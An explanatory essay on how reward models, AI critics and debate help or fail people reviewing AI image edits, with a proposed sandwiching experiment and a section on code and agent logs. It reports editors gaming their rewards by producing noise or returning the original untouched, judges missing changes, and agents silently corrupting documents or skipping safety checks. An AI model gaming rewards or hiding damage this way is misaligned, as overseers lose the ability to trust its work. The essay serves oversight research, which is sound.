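Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers of image editors often use reward models instead. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained one on more than 200,000 pairs of edits rated by trained annotators, whose instructions covered unrequested changes. The model still sometimes gave high scores to edits that needlessly altered much of the background, possibly because annotators had to give a single score for both how well the requested edit was done and whether anything else had changed. A good edit could therefore make up for a damaged background.

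In *SpatialReward*, Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) used that model to train an editor, which then altered parts of pictures that it should have left alone. They blame annotators who considered only whether an edit followed the instruction. That explanation doesn't fit the rubric Wu and colleagues published, so the annotators or the model may have missed some of the changes.

An AI judge can also receive both pictures and make little use of the original. Long and colleagues examined a judge's attention (the weights that govern how much each part of the input affects the output) on 776 examples. Most of the attention to the original fell on a few uninformative spots, so the judge was in effect reviewing the edited image alone. In one example, it missed that a doctor's mask had disappeared. Training a judge to draw boxes around the edited objects and refer back to them raised its agreement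 with human preferences from 74.3% to 77.8%, and further training raised it to 80.3%.

*PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested preservation separately, checking whether AI judges agreed with people about which of two edits better kept what should have stayed the same. On one benchmark, five existing reward models agreed with people 54–65% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 82.7%, and the paper's own larger model reached 84.7%.

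The researchers then used each reward model to train the same editor. After training with four of the five existing models, the editor preserved less of the original image than before on both versions of a standard test. On the first version, the worst of these models lowered the editor's preservation score from 8.86 to 8.47 out of 10, while the researchers' larger model raised it to 8.99. These differences are small, and the scores came from GPT-6.1 Sol, whose judgments differ from people's about a fifth of the time.

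Rewarding preservation alone doesn't work either. When Chen and colleagues rewarded an editor only for completing requests, its average quality score fell from 5.21 to 4.09 out of 10. When they rewarded it only for avoiding unrequested changes, it learned to produce noise, in which the AI judge listed no such changes. In *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an equal mix of the two goals taught an editor to return the original almost untouched. The researchers fixed this with the formula

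reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

where execution measures how well the editor carried out the request and consistency how well it preserved the rest. An untouched picture now earns almost nothing, because its execution score is close to zero. The formula still depends on a judge that can see the damage, and Zhao and colleagues found that general-purpose models often overlooked minor changes and scored edits too highly.

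Automated judges are known to miss some changes to faces. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers' vision-language judge couldn't reliably detect subtle shifts in a person's facial identity, so they added software that compares faces. That might not have protected Rhiannon Morgan, since a face can remain recognisable after its skin condition has disappeared. *EditScore* (2025) describes a reward model that gave zero to a portrait retouch because it failed to detect the skin smoothing the user had requested. A judge that can't detect smoothing also can't penalise an edit that adds it without being asked.

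### From searching to checking

A reviewer might do better checking a specific claim than searching a whole picture. An AI critic would compare the original and edited pictures and name a possible change, such as "the second digit on the price tag was a 3 and is now an 8". The reviewer would then look at the price tag and decide whether the claim is true and whether the change matters.

Using an AI critic to describe possible changes to reviewers is promising, because in the flicker experiments correct verbal cues helped people find the change even when half the cues were wrong. But the experimenters who wrote those cues knew what had changed, whereas a critic has to find the change first, and it can leave out real changes or report false ones.

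Omissions matter most when they make the reviewer less thorough. Let c be the share of harmful changes that the critic names, v the share of those that the reviewer confirms, and u the share of the remaining changes that the reviewer finds without help. Then

share caught = c × v + (1 − c) × u

A reviewer who catches 60% of changes alone would catch about 76% with a critic that names 70% of them, assuming the reviewer confirms 95% of the named changes and finds only 30% of the rest, which are harder. But the critic might name only 12%, the share of all differences that the best models found in the tests by Yosef and colleagues. At the same confirmation rate, the reviewer would then do worse than alone if they found less than 55% of the unnamed changes, which could easily happen through automation bias.

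Newer critics seem much better. Chen and colleagues had two people check 565 issues that their AI critic had listed for 960 edits. Both confirmed that 553 of the issues (98%) were visible in the pictures, so the critic rarely invented anything. They also found no obvious omission in 58 of the 60 groups of edits, but this is weaker evidence because they had to look for omissions by eye, which people are bad at. Testing the critic on planted changes would have been more reliable.

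A critic may also share the editor's weaknesses, especially if one company trained both on similar pictures. The problem gets worse if the developer uses the critic's verdicts to train the editor, since training will mostly remove the changes the critic flags. A review team would be safer with a critic that wasn't used to train the editor.

People don't always reject a critic's false claims, either. The closest test is *EduPanel* (2026), which planted errors in some of an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and had experts check the judgements. The experts caught 44% of the errors (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives) and objected to 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Checking whether a digit has changed should be easier than checking a judgement about teaching, but checking whether a changed expression does harm may not be.

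### What critique and debate have done for human judges

In 2022, before anyone tried AI critics on image edits, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also produced work that was harder to criticise, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. As models improve, better critiques may therefore only offset the added difficulty of finding flaws in their work.

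In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on code that people had deliberately added bugs to. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. This is encouraging for image review, where the person's main job would also be to reject false claims.

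A single critic can be persuasive and wrong, so some researchers prefer debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements from five experiments, using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read an exchange and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

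The starting accuracy was low partly by design, because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence or reliability, could improve on this. In the same study, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

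*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text, but didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when everyone had the same information. An image reviewer has both pictures, so the debaters' only advantage would be knowing where to look. If neither debater has noticed an altered digit, they will argue about something else. Debate therefore seems better suited to deciding whether a known change does harm than to finding one.

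### A sandwiching experiment for image edits

Researchers can test these methods with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI model is more capable than a group of non-experts, who can't do or check the task reliably, but less capable than a group of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get good results from the model without help from the experts, who only assess the outcome at the end. If a method works here, it might also work when no human expert is good enough to check the model's work.

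Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in which people answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person scored too high without help (84% and 89%, against averages of 57% and 49% for the others). The exclusions fit the design, which requires non-experts who need help, but they make the benefit look larger.

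No published study appears to have tried this with image edits. Experimenters could give an AI editor several hundred photographs, with a harmless request for each, such as giving someone a red jacket. In half the results, they would also plant one harmful change, such as an altered digit, a lightened face or a missing sign, and record its location. They would then have to run every picture through the same software, so that side effects didn't reveal which ones they had altered.

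Each participant would see every photograph only once, with the original beside it, and chance would decide who got which kind of help:

| Group | Help | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | None | Baseline |
| Non-experts | Claims from an AI critic that doesn't know the planted changes | Tests the method |
| Non-experts | Claims about parts of the picture chosen at random | Shows whether any prompt to look again would help as much |
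| Experts | Difference maps, zoom and unlimited time | Shows what careful review can achieve |

The experimenters would also score the critic's claims without any human check. The experts wouldn't know which changes were planted either. Their second job would be to find harmful changes that the editor made on its own and that are missing from the experimenters' records.

The main measure should be d′, so that greater suspicion alone doesn't count as an improvement. The experimenters could then calculate how much of the gap to the experts the method closes:

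share of gap closed = (assisted d′ − unaided d′) / (expert d′ − unaided d′)

If non-experts had a d′ of 0.84 alone and 1.5 with the critic, and experts had 2.5, the critic would close about 40% of the gap between non-experts and experts. Other useful measures are whether people mark the right place, how long they take, and how often they accept the critic's fabricated claims.

The method would fail if the critic's claims raised d′ no more than the random claims did. It would also fail as a form of human oversight if the critic alone did as well as the critic and person together. Even if average detection improved, the method could make one kind of harm more likely to get through. This would happen if, for example, the critic never named altered digits and people with the critic caught fewer of them than people without it.

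To detect that, the experimenters would have to compare the groups on the changes the critic omitted. They would need roughly 385 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 60% to 50%. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same person or of the same picture aren't independent. They should also keep some kinds of change out of all the practice rounds. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to correct it.

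The share of harmful edits also matters. Half the pictures in this design contain one, so the critic would usually have a real harmful change to report. In an ordinary queue, reviewers would check many false claims for each true one and might start to dismiss them all. They might instead trust the critic too much if it is nearly always right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is hard to help people judge a system they know is usually correct. A second round with few harmful edits would show which problem is worse.

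### Code, documents and agents' logs

Comparing two versions of a text is much easier than comparing two photographs. A standard program can list every character that differs, even a single digit that an AI system changed in a contract. The reviewer doesn't have to set a threshold or pick out real changes from stray specks, as with photographs.

Even with a list of differences between the two versions, the reviewer must still work out what each change means. Replacing "<" with "<=" in a program adds one character, which may let an extra person into a restricted system or make no difference. A new definition on page 2 of a contract can change the meaning of a clause on page 40, where the comparison marks nothing. If an AI system rewrites a whole file, the list of differences may be as long as the file, and the reviewer must again search for the changes that matter.

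Such errors are common when AI systems edit the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 fields, from programming to music notation. Even the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 rounds. The errors were few but severe, and nothing drew attention to them. Newer, stronger models may do better. An exact comparison would have shown every altered line, but with the errors mixed in among the changes the user wanted.

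Unlike a photograph, code can be run, so tests can show whether a program still gives the right answers after an edit, at least in the cases they cover. But many people who ask AI systems for software never had an earlier version to compare. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching roles to such users, who can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check what they get. The only original is the user's idea of the software, so a critic would have to ask about that idea before it could identify a departure from it.

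The logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are even less like paired photographs. A log might show that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether anyone still needed the files. If the agent skipped a safety check, the log may have no entry for it. Comparing the files and settings before and after the task would help reviewers judge the deletion, and a list of required steps would help them notice the skipped check.

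Claim-checking carries over best to tasks where checking a claim is much easier than finding the problem. This is true of photographs, where a glance at the right place is often enough. With code, testing a critic's claim that a function fails on empty input takes seconds, but judging a claim that a new design will be hard to maintain may take longer than writing the code did. We can't infer from the flicker experiments how people will handle the second kind of claim, because the difficulty in those experiments came from not looking in the right place, and a programmer can read the right line several times without understanding what it does.
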